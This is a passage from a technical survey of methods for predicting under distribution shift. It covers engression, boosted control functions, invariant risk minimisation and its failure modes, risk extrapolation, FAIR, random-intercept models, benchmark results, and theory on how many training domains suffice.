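with $\eta$ independent of $X$. Patients on the same recorded dose then differ as if they had received different doses, and the spread of their responses traces out the curve on either side of that dose.

For example, suppose $g$ is increasing, $\eta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and training doses stop at 10. Among patients on dose 10, 97.7% have $\eta$ below 2, so the 97.7% quantile of their responses equals $g(12)$. If the noise is unbounded, all the quantiles at a single dose together determine $g$ everywhere. A larger standard deviation of $\eta$ gives information about $g$ at higher doses. With a standard deviation of 2, the same quantile equals $g(14)$. To use this information, the analyst has to estimate the whole distribution of the response, whereas least squares estimates only its mean.

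In practice, the method cannot extrapolate as far. With a standard deviation of 1, estimating $g(14)$ from data at dose 10 requires a quantile that only about one patient in 32,000 exceeds.

Engression replaces the assumption of linearity with the assumption that noise is added to the input before the function is applied, which an analyst can check within the training range. In the example, the 97.7% quantile at dose 8 should equal the median at dose 10, since both are $g(10)$. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the same structure holds at higher doses. The noise must also be independent of the input, so the argument fails when doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Engression therefore addresses extrapolation but not hidden confounding. *Progression* relies on a more generic extrapolation principle, but acknowledges that a method built for noise before the function will be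 more effective when the data have that structure.

### Boosted control functions

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, handle nonlinear functions under hidden confounding, including cases where the training data do not identify the causal function. Their model is

$$X = MZ + V, \qquad Y = f_0(X) + U,$$

where $Z$ is an exogenous variable that the analyst records during training, such as a hospital label. The noise terms $U$ and $V$ can be correlated with each other but are independent of $Z$. Shifts change the distribution of $Z$ only.

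The analyst first computes $V = X - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]$, which for hospital labels is the difference between a patient's inputs and the hospital's average. The next step is to regress the response on both $X$ and $V$. In this model,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, V] = f_0(X) + \gamma_0(V), \qquad \gamma_0(V) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid V].$$

The regression can separate the two functions because the same dose may be high for one hospital and low for another, so patients with equal $X$ have different $V$.

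If $Z$ shifts fewer directions than there are inputs, several pairs of functions fit equally well. Suppose that the doses of two drugs rise together, with $X_1 = Z + V_1$ and $X_2 = Z + V_2$, and that $f_0 = x_1$ and $\gamma_0 = v_1$. The pair $2x_1 - x_2$ and $v_2$ has the same sum. Gnecco and colleagues therefore target a different function, the *boosted control function*,

$$f_\star(x) = f_0(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_0(V) \mid R^\top X = R^\top x\big],$$

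where the columns of $R$ span the directions that $Z$ never shifts. The added term uses whatever those directions reveal about the confounder.

In the two-drug example, that direction is the difference between the doses. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent and normal with variance 1, both pairs give $f_\star = 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$. Its risk is 0.5 below that of the causal function, however far $Z$ moves.

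This method assumes a linear effect of $Z$ on the inputs rather than a linear effect of the inputs on the response. It also requires either that no test distribution puts probability outside the training support or that the candidate functions satisfy a version of Assumption 2. The method deals with the confounding, but the analyst still has to supply the extrapolation rule. When $Z$ is a hospital label, the function $\gamma_0$ must also be linear and the hospitals' input ranges must overlap.

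One of their examples shows why the ranges must overlap. Two hospitals have average doses of $-1$ and $+1$ relative to the overall mean. Within each hospital, doses deviate from the average by $V$, uniform between $-1$ and $1$. The dose has no effect, and $Y = V + U$, where $U$ has the same distribution as $V$. All doses at the first hospital are negative and all doses at the second are positive, so a flexible predictor can identify the hospital from the dose, subtract that hospital's average and recover $V$ exactly. If it predicts $V$, its error is $U$, which has the same distribution at both hospitals. Its training risk is $1/3$, compared with $2/3$ for the causal function.

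At a new hospital with an average dose of 3, a predictor that stays constant beyond the training range has a risk of $5/3$, while the causal function's risk is still $2/3$. A linear predictor can't do this, because only a slope of zero gives both hospitals the same average error.

In a third training hospital with an average dose of 0, the flexible predictor's errors would also average zero, but their variance would be $4/3$ instead of $1/3$. Comparing variances would therefore reveal the problem, but methods that require only equal average errors would accept the predictor.

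Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function is minimax when the shifts in $Z$ can be strong enough to remove any other useful information about the confounder. Their simulations used 10 inputs, 5 exogenous variables, 1,000 training cases and random decision trees as the causal functions. As the standard deviation of $Z$ at test time rose to 10 times its training value, their estimator's error stayed roughly constant and close to the theoretical minimum, and was lower than that of the true causal function. Least squares did better than their estimator when nothing shifted and much worse under strong shifts, especially when $Z$ shifted in many directions. Extrapolation was probably easy here, because the true functions were decision trees and the estimator used random forests, both of which are constant beyond their outermost splits.

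On real data, the researchers predicted median house values in 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods from the 1990 census, using inputs such as income, house age and temperature. Latitude and longitude served as $Z$, and they trained on some regions and tested on others. They left the coordinates out of the inputs because a model has no basis for using a latitude absent from its training data. With boosted trees for both methods, the new method had lower test error than least squares on three of the regional splits, including training on the north and testing on the south. On the other splits, and on held-out data from the training regions, the two performed similarly.

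## Invariance training for classifiers and neural networks

The estimators in the previous sections need inputs that someone has measured and named, such as drug doses. But a chest X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes pneumonia or results from it. A neural network that classifies X-rays may rely on the appearance of the lung tissue, which means the same thing in every hospital. It may also rely on a mark that one hospital's portable scanner leaves on images of its sickest patients.

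Researchers have mostly used *invariance training* to make a network ignore the mark. The analyst collects data from several environments and keeps only the relations between inputs and label that hold in all of them, assuming they will also hold in new environments. The methods differ in what they require to be the same across environments.

### Testing subsets of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced the first of these methods, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), in 2016 for named inputs. For every subset of the inputs, the analyst fits one model to the pooled data from all environments and tests whether its errors have the same distribution in each. ICP returns the inputs common to every subset that passes.

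The direct causes of $Y$ should pass the test, because their errors are the noise in the equation for $Y$, which is the same in every environment. If they do pass, ICP's result cannot contain any other inputs. According to *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), ICP therefore keeps the probability of including a wrong input below a chosen level, but it may miss important inputs or return none.

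Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. If the environments shift $X_1$ and also change how $X_2$ responds to $Y$, only the subset $\{X_1\}$ passes, and ICP returns $X_1$. If they change only how $X_2$ responds, then $Y$ has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty subset passes too and ICP returns nothing. Hidden confounding can also make ICP return nothing. In the vasopressor example, if two hospitals dose by different rules, the errors differ between them whether or not the model uses the dose, so no subset passes.

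The number of subsets is also a problem. Twenty inputs have more than a million, and an image has far more than 20 pixels.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the subset with a learned *representation* $\Phi(x)$, the numbers that a network computes from its input. A classifier $w$ turns these numbers into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

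$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R_e(\tilde w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

If $w$ can be any function and the loss is squared error or the logistic loss, this constraint requires the average label among cases with the same representation to be equal in all environments where such cases occur. For example, if 90% of the X-rays with the scanner mark show pneumonia at one hospital and 60% at another, no classifier that uses the mark can be best at both, so the representation has to leave the mark out.

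Solving this problem exactly is impractical, because every candidate representation requires its own search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. The network outputs its prediction $\varphi(x)$ directly, and the classifier is a single number $w$, fixed at 1. The objective is

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_e \left[ R_e(\varphi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\varphi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

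The derivative measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in environment $e$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. A larger $\lambda$ pushes training harder towards predictions that no such rescaling would improve in any environment.

A hidden confounder can prevent IRM from finding a useful predictor. In the one-input example, where $X = A + n$ and $Y = X + u$, the best slope is 1.5 in the first training environment and 1.25 in the second. Among linear predictors, only a slope of zero satisfies IRM's constraint, so the IRM predictor ignores the input. Its worst-case risk for shifts up to $m = 18$ is 24, compared with 2 for the causal slope.

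### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, require only that the risk be similar in every environment. Their method, REx, starts from group DRO, which minimises the largest weighted average of the training risks with weights of at least zero. REx lets the weights go down to a negative number $\lambda_{\min}$. With $k$ training environments the objective becomes

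$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e q_e = 1 \\ q_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_e q_e R_e \;=\; (1 - k\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e.$$

Negative weights magnify the differences between the training environments, so the method guards against larger shifts of the same kind. A simpler variant, V-REx, minimises $\sum_e R_e + \tau\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on unequal risks.

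In the one-input example, the second environment always has the higher risk, and the REx objective reduces to $R_0 + (1-\lambda_{\min})(R_1 - R_0)$. This is the DRIG objective with $\gamma = 1 - \lambda_{\min}$. Setting $\lambda_{\min} = -8$ gives the slope 1.05, which is minimax for $m = 18$. The two risks are equal only at the causal slope, so REx recovers it in an example where IRM fails.

Krueger and colleagues prove a related result for linear structural models without hidden confounders. If the training data include three different fixed settings of each input, any predictor with the same risk in all these environments has the causal coefficients. This holds because, when an input is set to $c$, the risk of a wrong predictor is a quadratic function of $c$, which can take the same value at two settings but not at three.

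This reasoning fails when noise levels differ between environments. In the earlier example of two groups with noise variances of 1 and 9, a model can have equal risks only if it predicts badly in the less noisy group. The group DRO objective gives no incentive to improve predictions there, whereas the REx objective gives an incentive to make them worse. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, REx did poorly when the noise varied between environments. IRM did well because it depends on which classifier is best in each environment, not on how accurate that classifier is.

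Krueger and colleagues also compared the methods on Colored MNIST, the dataset of coloured handwritten digits on which Jalaldoust and colleagues tested their algorithm. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognised every shape correctly and ignored colour would score 75%. Colour agrees with the label in most of the training images but in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
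|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

These figures overstate how well IRM and V-REx perform, because Krueger and colleagues reused settings that the IRM researchers had tuned on the test environment. Krueger and colleagues then made the task harder by also changing the mix of digits or shades between the training environments, and tried 340 random settings at each level of difficulty. In the hardest versions, no IRM setting did better than chance, while between 2% and 24% of V-REx settings did, depending on the type of change. An analyst with no data from the test environment would struggle to tell which settings work.

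### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM often fails even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so poor tuning is not the only obstacle.

In their model, the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A set of *invariant features* is normally distributed around $Y\mu_c$, with the same $\mu_c$ and the same variance in every environment. Another $d_e$ *environmental features* are normally distributed around $Y\mu_e$, and both $\mu_e$ and the variance can change between environments. The network receives a mixture of all the features and could in principle recover each one.

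Suppose first that the mixture and the representation are linear. If there are more training environments than environmental features, then, apart from degenerate cases, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier uses only invariant features. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint. It has lower risk than the best predictor that uses only invariant features, so the IRM solution relies on environmental features.

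Suppose that two laboratory tests are informative about sepsis mainly because of how staff order them. Half the patients have sepsis, and within each class the two tests are uncorrelated with variance 1. For patients with sepsis, the tests have means $(1, 0.5)$ at the first hospital and $(0.5, 1)$ at the second. For patients without sepsis, the signs are reversed. The best weight for each test differs between the hospitals, but at both hospitals the sum of the tests has mean 1.5 for patients with sepsis, mean −1.5 for those without, and variance 2 within each class. The sum therefore appears invariant, even though it is informative mainly because of how staff order the tests.

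If a truly invariant feature has mean 0.5, it gives 69% accuracy by itself. Adding the sum of the two tests raises accuracy to 88% at both hospitals. At a new hospital where both tests have the opposite association with sepsis, the combined predictor's accuracy falls to 23%, while the invariant feature alone still gives 69%. A third training hospital with means $(1, 1)$ would have exposed the problem, because no weighted combination of the tests has the same mean at all three.

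With 20 environmental features, the analyst needs 21 training environments. Five would leave 16 independent combinations of those features that satisfy the invariance constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor without any invariant features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the best invariant predictor in training. In the sepsis example, the sum of the two tests alone gives 86% accuracy.

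"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" (Rosenfeld et al., 2021) constructs a nonlinear predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. The construction places a ball around the centre of each training environment, in the space of environmental features, that is large enough to hold almost all of that environment's cases. The representation contains only the invariant features inside the balls, and both invariant and environmental features outside them. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, and balls with a radius about 1.2 times the typical distance of a case from its centre, at most 3 in 100 trillion training cases fall outside, so the IRMv1 penalty is practically zero.

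If a new environment's centre lies far enough outside all the balls, this predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly every case. If the environmental features there are also strongly associated with the label in the opposite direction, its error rate is at least about 97.5%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the space of possible ones, in which case ordinary training or DRO should do just as well. They extend the argument to REx and similar methods.

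Krueger and colleagues reply that the theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. Similarly, some settings of a network's weights fit the training set and fail on everything else, yet networks often generalise. This is a fair point about what training is likely to find, but the construction still shows that a low penalty on the training data is not evidence that a network has learned an invariant relation.

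### Too weak a check

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that adding environments does not fix. They reduce Colored MNIST to two features, $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for colour, each $+1$ or $-1$. Shape disagrees with the label with the same probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while colour disagrees with a probability $\beta_e$ that varies between environments.

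With $\alpha = 0.25$ and training environments at $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$, as in the original experiment, IRM works as intended, predicting $0.5X_1$ and ignoring colour. Problems appear when shape is more reliable, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and training environments at $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$. The losses in the table are half the mean squared error.

| Method | Prediction if $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ | Prediction if $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
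|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, any classifier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

With a linear classifier, IRM relies on colour more than ordinary training does and has a higher loss when the colours reverse. IRMv1 approaches the IRM predictor as $\lambda$ grows, so a stronger penalty makes the result worse.

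For squared error, the condition that no rescaling lowers the loss is $\mathbb{E}_e[\varphi^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[\varphi Y]$. If the predictions change sign when both inputs do, as in the table, both sides are linear functions of $\beta_e$, so a predictor that satisfies the condition in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Four such predictors satisfy it at $\alpha = 0.1$: zero, the correct one, the one in the last row of the table, and that one with its two values swapped. IRM picks whichever has the lowest training loss, and Kamath and colleagues find that this is the one in the last row for any collection of environments with $\beta_e$ below 0.28, even an infinite one.

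The condition is too weak because a single number $w$ rescales all the predictions together. Among images for which the bad predictor gives 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other, so the relation is not invariant. The predictions are too low for these images and too high for those where the predictor gives 0.96, and the two errors cancel in the derivative with respect to $w$. A linear classifier on a longer representation has the same weakness, because it allows the same predictors.

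Neural networks trained on the full images partly reproduced the result. In the first problem, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ordinary training, but in the second, the two methods performed about equally. When Kamath and colleagues chose the model by its training objective, its test loss was about the same as that of always predicting zero.

IRM is also fragile with limited data, because samples differ by chance and so hardly any predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed $\alpha$ and $\beta_e$ by at most 0.005 in three environments where IRM had worked, the linear version returned only the zero predictor. A fixed, moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

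They also ask when an invariance found in training holds elsewhere. If the environments depend on a parameter through a formula that a power series can represent, as with $\beta_e$ here, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors of the full version of IRM. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the distribution can start to change in a different way beyond the training range. The analyst therefore again needs an assumption about how the distribution changes outside that range.

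### Guarantees when the inputs have names

Both failures arise because a feature that would fail the check alone can pass it in combination with another. Gu and colleagues avoid this with FAIR (focused adversarial invariance regularisation), which returns to choosing among named inputs. It fits a predictor $g$ against an opponent $f_e$ in each environment:

$$\min_g \max_{f_e}\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\tfrac12 (Y - g(X))^2\big] + \gamma \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - g(X))\,f_e(X) - \tfrac12 f_e(X)^2\big].$$

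The opponent may be any function, such as a neural network, of the inputs that $g$ uses. The optimal opponent is the gap between $g$ and the best predictor from those inputs in environment $e$. The penalty therefore equals half the mean square of that gap, and is zero only if $g$ is the best predictor from its inputs in every environment.

In the example of Kamath and colleagues, a predictor that uses both shape and colour can't be best in two environments at once, so it always incurs a penalty, whereas $0.8X_1$ does not. Working through the objective shows that FAIR chooses $0.8X_1$ if $\gamma$ is large enough, and that the required $\gamma$ is smaller when the environments differ more. With training environments at $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$, $\gamma$ must exceed about 50, but with the second at $0.4$, about 2.3 is enough.

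The two laboratory tests now fail the invariance check too. A predictor that uses their sum uses both tests, so the opponent can weight them separately, and their best weights differ between the hospitals.

The guarantee assumes that the conditional mean of $Y$ given some set of inputs $S^\star$ is the same in every environment. It also needs a heterogeneity condition. If adding a set $S$ to $S^\star$ would bias the pooled regression, the conditional mean of $Y$ given $S$ must differ between at least two training environments. Given enough data and a $\gamma$ above a fixed threshold, the estimate then converges about as fast as if the analyst had known $S^\star$. Two environments can suffice. Gu and colleagues call the condition minimal because, if it fails, another set of inputs also has a stable relation with $Y$ and the analyst cannot tell from the data which set is $S^\star$.

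The inputs FAIR selects depend on how varied the environments are. In an example with 11 inputs, $S^\star$ contains eight of them when there are no interventions on the inputs, and three after four environments with different interventions.

FAIR does not solve the problem for X-rays. A network that takes pixels as input can compute the sum of two environmental features as a new feature, which FAIR would then treat as one input. Like ICP, FAIR assumes that no hidden confounder links the inputs in $S^\star$ to the response.

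### When the environment affects the label

FAIR and the methods before it assume that some relation is stable. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that hospitals may use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. Two patients with identical lungs can then get different labels, and in general no representation of the X-ray makes the label independent of the hospital.

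Suppose that $Y = X + a + \text{noise}$, where the offset $a$ is $+1$ at one hospital and $-1$ at another, and $X$ has the same distribution at both. No representation satisfies the IRM constraint, not even one that discards $X$, because the average label differs between the hospitals. Yet predicting $X$ is the sensible choice at a new hospital whose offset is unknown and could be positive or negative.

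Slavutsky and Blei therefore model the offsets. Their *random-intercept model* adds an offset to the network's output for each environment, drawn at random from a normal distribution whose variance they estimate. They train the network by maximum likelihood, averaging over the possible offsets. At a new hospital the offset is unknown, and if the labels are yes-or-no and the model is logistic, the predicted class depends only on the network's shared output. They aim for low average risk over environments drawn from the same population as the training ones, so their method gives no worst-case guarantee.

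They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour does affect the label, by an amount that varies between environments. In every test environment, it came closer to the best possible accuracy than ordinary training, IRM and V-REx did. They also predicted whether molecules would be active in four laboratory assays, treating each group of molecules that share a core structure as an environment. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

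| Assay | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8 | 86.2 ± 7.0 | 80.6 ± 16.3 | 90.8 ± 0.7 |
| 686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 72.1 ± 15.1 | 72.1 ± 15.8 | 82.8 ± 0.0 |
| 504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2 | 65.3 ± 18.6 | 66.3 ± 23.1 | 86.6 ± 0.0 |
| 686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4 | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 69.3 ± 7.9 | 77.1 ± 0.2 |

The random-intercept model has the highest accuracy on every assay, and its probabilities are also the most accurate. Results vary so much between runs of the other methods that the table doesn't show how IRM and V-REx rank against ordinary training. The very small spread in the last column also needs an explanation, because a model that called almost every molecule inactive would give nearly the same accuracy in every run, and the comparison doesn't include such a constant baseline.

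### Results on benchmarks

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a suite of image datasets for comparing these methods under the same rules. They found that no method reliably outperformed well-tuned ordinary training, which suggested that researchers had owed many earlier gains to tuning on the test data. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on the four cheapest datasets in the suite, choosing its settings with held-out data from the training environments only. These are the average accuracies in percent over three splits of the data:

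| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

IRM and V-REx always score within 1.3 points of ordinary training. The tie on Colored MNIST is the most informative result, because Arjovsky and colleagues created that task to demonstrate IRM. The other datasets contain ordinary objects in different collections or styles, such as photographs and sketches. As with most image data, these shifts are mostly covariate shift, so the methods have little unstable correlation to remove.

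*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRM also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Krueger and colleagues note that some later methods improved results on WILDS, including one that requires a model's probabilities to be accurate in every training environment. In a 2021 study of models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but helped more when the researchers built environments in which a known bias varied.

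Grunenwald and colleagues built environments from three datasets, in which the task was to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, or the genre of a film from its plot. In each dataset, they created a misleading shortcut in one of three ways. They inserted extra words that depended on the label, let a hidden factor influence both the label and the words, or selected texts so that a feature and the label tended to occur together. With the first and third methods, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test time. The second method used a similar reversal.

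The researchers used a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on them. The table shows test accuracy in percent after the reversal, first for ordinary training and then for IRMv1.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the words | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
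| Hidden factor | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 performed best in all nine settings, but lost 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. Its test accuracy tended to rise as the training environments became more different. When the environments were identical, there were no differences to learn from, and it behaved like ordinary training.

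The design suits IRM. Each experiment has one shortcut and two environments, which is roughly the favourable case by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. The shortcut reverses completely at test time, which is the worst possible shift for ordinary training. Because the language model stayed fixed, training could not build the kind of nonlinear representation that defeats the penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues list the fixed model and the artificial shortcuts among the study's limitations.

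The researchers then ran a more realistic test on 397,000 short biographies, predicting which of two professions each person has. Gender is associated with profession in this corpus. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training set, 80% in another and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy was only 47%, which is below chance.

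In a final experiment, actors' names were inserted into 5% of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, ordinary training was 57% accurate and IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ was 67% accurate. On the original reviews, IRMv1 was less accurate, at 72% against 76%. Averaged over all test conditions, accuracy was 73.9% with ordinary training, 74.5% with $\lambda = 10$ and 70.4% with $\lambda = 100$. An analyst who expects only some reviews to contain a misleading name would gain almost nothing from the penalty.

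## How many training domains, and how different

Most experiments in the previous section trained on two to five environments, which the papers below call domains. The theory there counted environments against an adversary. Rosenfeld and colleagues required more environments than environmental features, because a new environment could reverse any of those features. An analyst may be content with a milder assumption, that the next hospital comes at random from the same population of hospitals as the training ones. If $\mathbb{Q}$ is that population, the aim is a predictor $f$ with

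$$\Pr_{e \sim \mathbb{Q}}\big[R_e(f) \le \tau\big] \ge 1 - \eta,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk and $\eta$ is the fraction of environments that the analyst agrees to leave unprotected.

Such a guarantee doesn't require a causal model, linearity or a list of allowed shifts. But it allows the predictor to do arbitrarily badly in a fraction $\eta$ of hospitals, and it covers only the population that the training data came from. When a study uses whichever hospitals share their records, those hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals, so it is often unclear which population they represent.

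A low average risk across environments does not guarantee a low risk in each one. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error rate of 0.25 can mean no errors in three-quarters of the environments and an error on every example in the rest. Ordinary training on pooled data also favours a classifier with error 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the other half over one with error 0.3 everywhere.

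### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues ask how many environments the analyst must sample. They assume that some classifier in the class under consideration has an error rate below $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment, where $\alpha$ is a margin. They assume nothing about how the environments are related.

The number of training environments needed depends on how varied the classifiers' patterns of success and failure across environments can be. A set of environments is *shattered* if, however it is divided into two parts, some classifier has an error rate below $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment in the first part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the second. The *domain shattering dimension* is the size of the largest shattered set.

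In an invented example, a severity score runs from 0 to 4, and four classifiers predict sepsis when the score is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. At hospital A, 60% of patients score 0 and are well, and 40% score 2 and have sepsis. At hospital B, 60% score 0 and are well, 20% score 1 and have sepsis, and 20% score 3 and are well. Let $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so an error rate below 0.25 is good and one above 0.3 is bad.

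| Predict sepsis from a score of | Error at A | Error at B | Good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | both |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | A only |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | neither |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | B only |

All four combinations of good and bad results at hospitals A and B occur, so the classifiers shatter the pair, and the dimension is 2 if there are no other hospitals. A good result at A therefore does not determine the result at B. These four classifiers could not shatter three hospitals, because that would require eight combinations.

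Now suppose there is a large population of hospitals, and that one of the four classifiers is good in all of them. The analyst measures every classifier's error in $n$ randomly drawn hospitals and keeps the one with the smallest maximum error, which is the group DRO objective. If a classifier is bad in more than 10% of hospitals, the chance that it is bad in none of the $n$ drawn is at most $0.9^n$. There are at most three such classifiers, so the chance of keeping one is at most $3 \times 0.9^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 39$. For classifiers that are bad in more than 5% of hospitals, the same guarantee takes 80 hospitals.

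Most classes contain infinitely many classifiers, so counting them is impossible, and the dimension $d$ takes the place of the count. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the same procedure leaves unprotected a fraction of environments of order at most

$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, although the proof uses a slightly larger family of environments and a somewhat stricter error threshold. The number of environments needed therefore grows roughly as $d/\eta$.

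In this theory, diversity among environments can only increase the amount of sampling needed. Two hospitals can look very different without raising the dimension, as long as every classifier that is good at one is acceptable at the other. If the classifiers' error rates in every environment lie within $\alpha/2$ of their rates in one of $k$ reference environments, the dimension is at most $k$. In the linear models of earlier sections, differences between environments helped because they identified the causal coefficients. Dwork and colleagues have no structural model for such differences to identify.

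The VC dimension, the standard measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of individual cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a class with VC dimension $v$, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order $v \log(1/\alpha)$, and some classes reach this bound. Classifiers that apply a cut-off to a score have VC dimension 1. For these classifiers, Dwork and colleagues' construction at $\tau = 0.3$ shatters four environments with a margin of 0.01 and seven with a margin of 0.001.

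Without a margin, the dimension can be infinite. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that return a set of possible labels. A predictor passes in an environment if, for every label, the set contains that label for a chosen share of the patients who have it. Linear predictors with one input can shatter at most twice as many environments as there are labels, but with two or more inputs they can shatter any number, so no number of training environments gives a guarantee for every linear predictor. Because there is no margin, pass rates just above and just below the requirement count as different results, however close they are.

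Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a guarantee by restricting the environments. The inputs must be normally distributed given the label, and for each label the covariance matrices must be the same in all environments up to a scale factor. The number of environments that suffices is then of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|^2\big(p + \log(|\mathcal{Y}|/\delta)\big)}{\eta^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels and $p$ the number of inputs. For two labels, ten inputs and $\eta = 0.1$ with 95% confidence, the expression is about 5,500, before a constant that the theorem leaves unstated. Few studies have that many hospitals, so the theorem is more useful for what it permits in principle than for planning.

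### Quantile risk minimisation

Dwork and colleagues fix the acceptable risk and bound the fraction of environments that exceed it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, fix the fraction and look for the predictor with the lowest risk:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim \mathbb{Q}}\big[R_e(f) \le t\big] \ge 1 - \eta.$$

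For a given $f$, the smallest $t$ is the $(1-\eta)$ quantile of the risk of $f$ across environments. With $\eta = 0$ this is the worst-case problem over the population of environments, and with $\eta = 0.5$ it minimises the median risk.

In the one-input example, where the causal slope is 1, the risk increases with the mean squared shift, so the quantile problem is the earlier minimax problem with the shift limit set to the same quantile of the mean squared shift. Suppose 90% of hospitals have a mean squared shift of at most 2, and the rest go up to 18. At $\eta = 0.1$ the best slope is 1.25, which gives a risk of at most 1.75 in that 90% and up to 2.75 in the others. At $\eta = 0$ the best slope is 1.05, which gives a risk of at most 1.95 in every hospital. The analyst no longer has to guess a maximum shift, but has to choose what fraction of hospitals the guarantee leaves out.

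With few training environments, the largest training risk probably understates how large the risk can be in new ones. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the training risks, with a tail that extends past the largest one, and minimise its $1-\eta$ quantile. If the fitted distribution is normal, the objective is the mean training risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.28 for $\eta = 0.1$ and 2.33 for $\eta = 0.01$. As $\eta$ approaches zero, this multiple grows without bound and forces the training risks to be equal, as in REx. In that limit, the method recovers the causal coefficients under assumptions that include a linear equation for $Y$ and equal noise in all environments.

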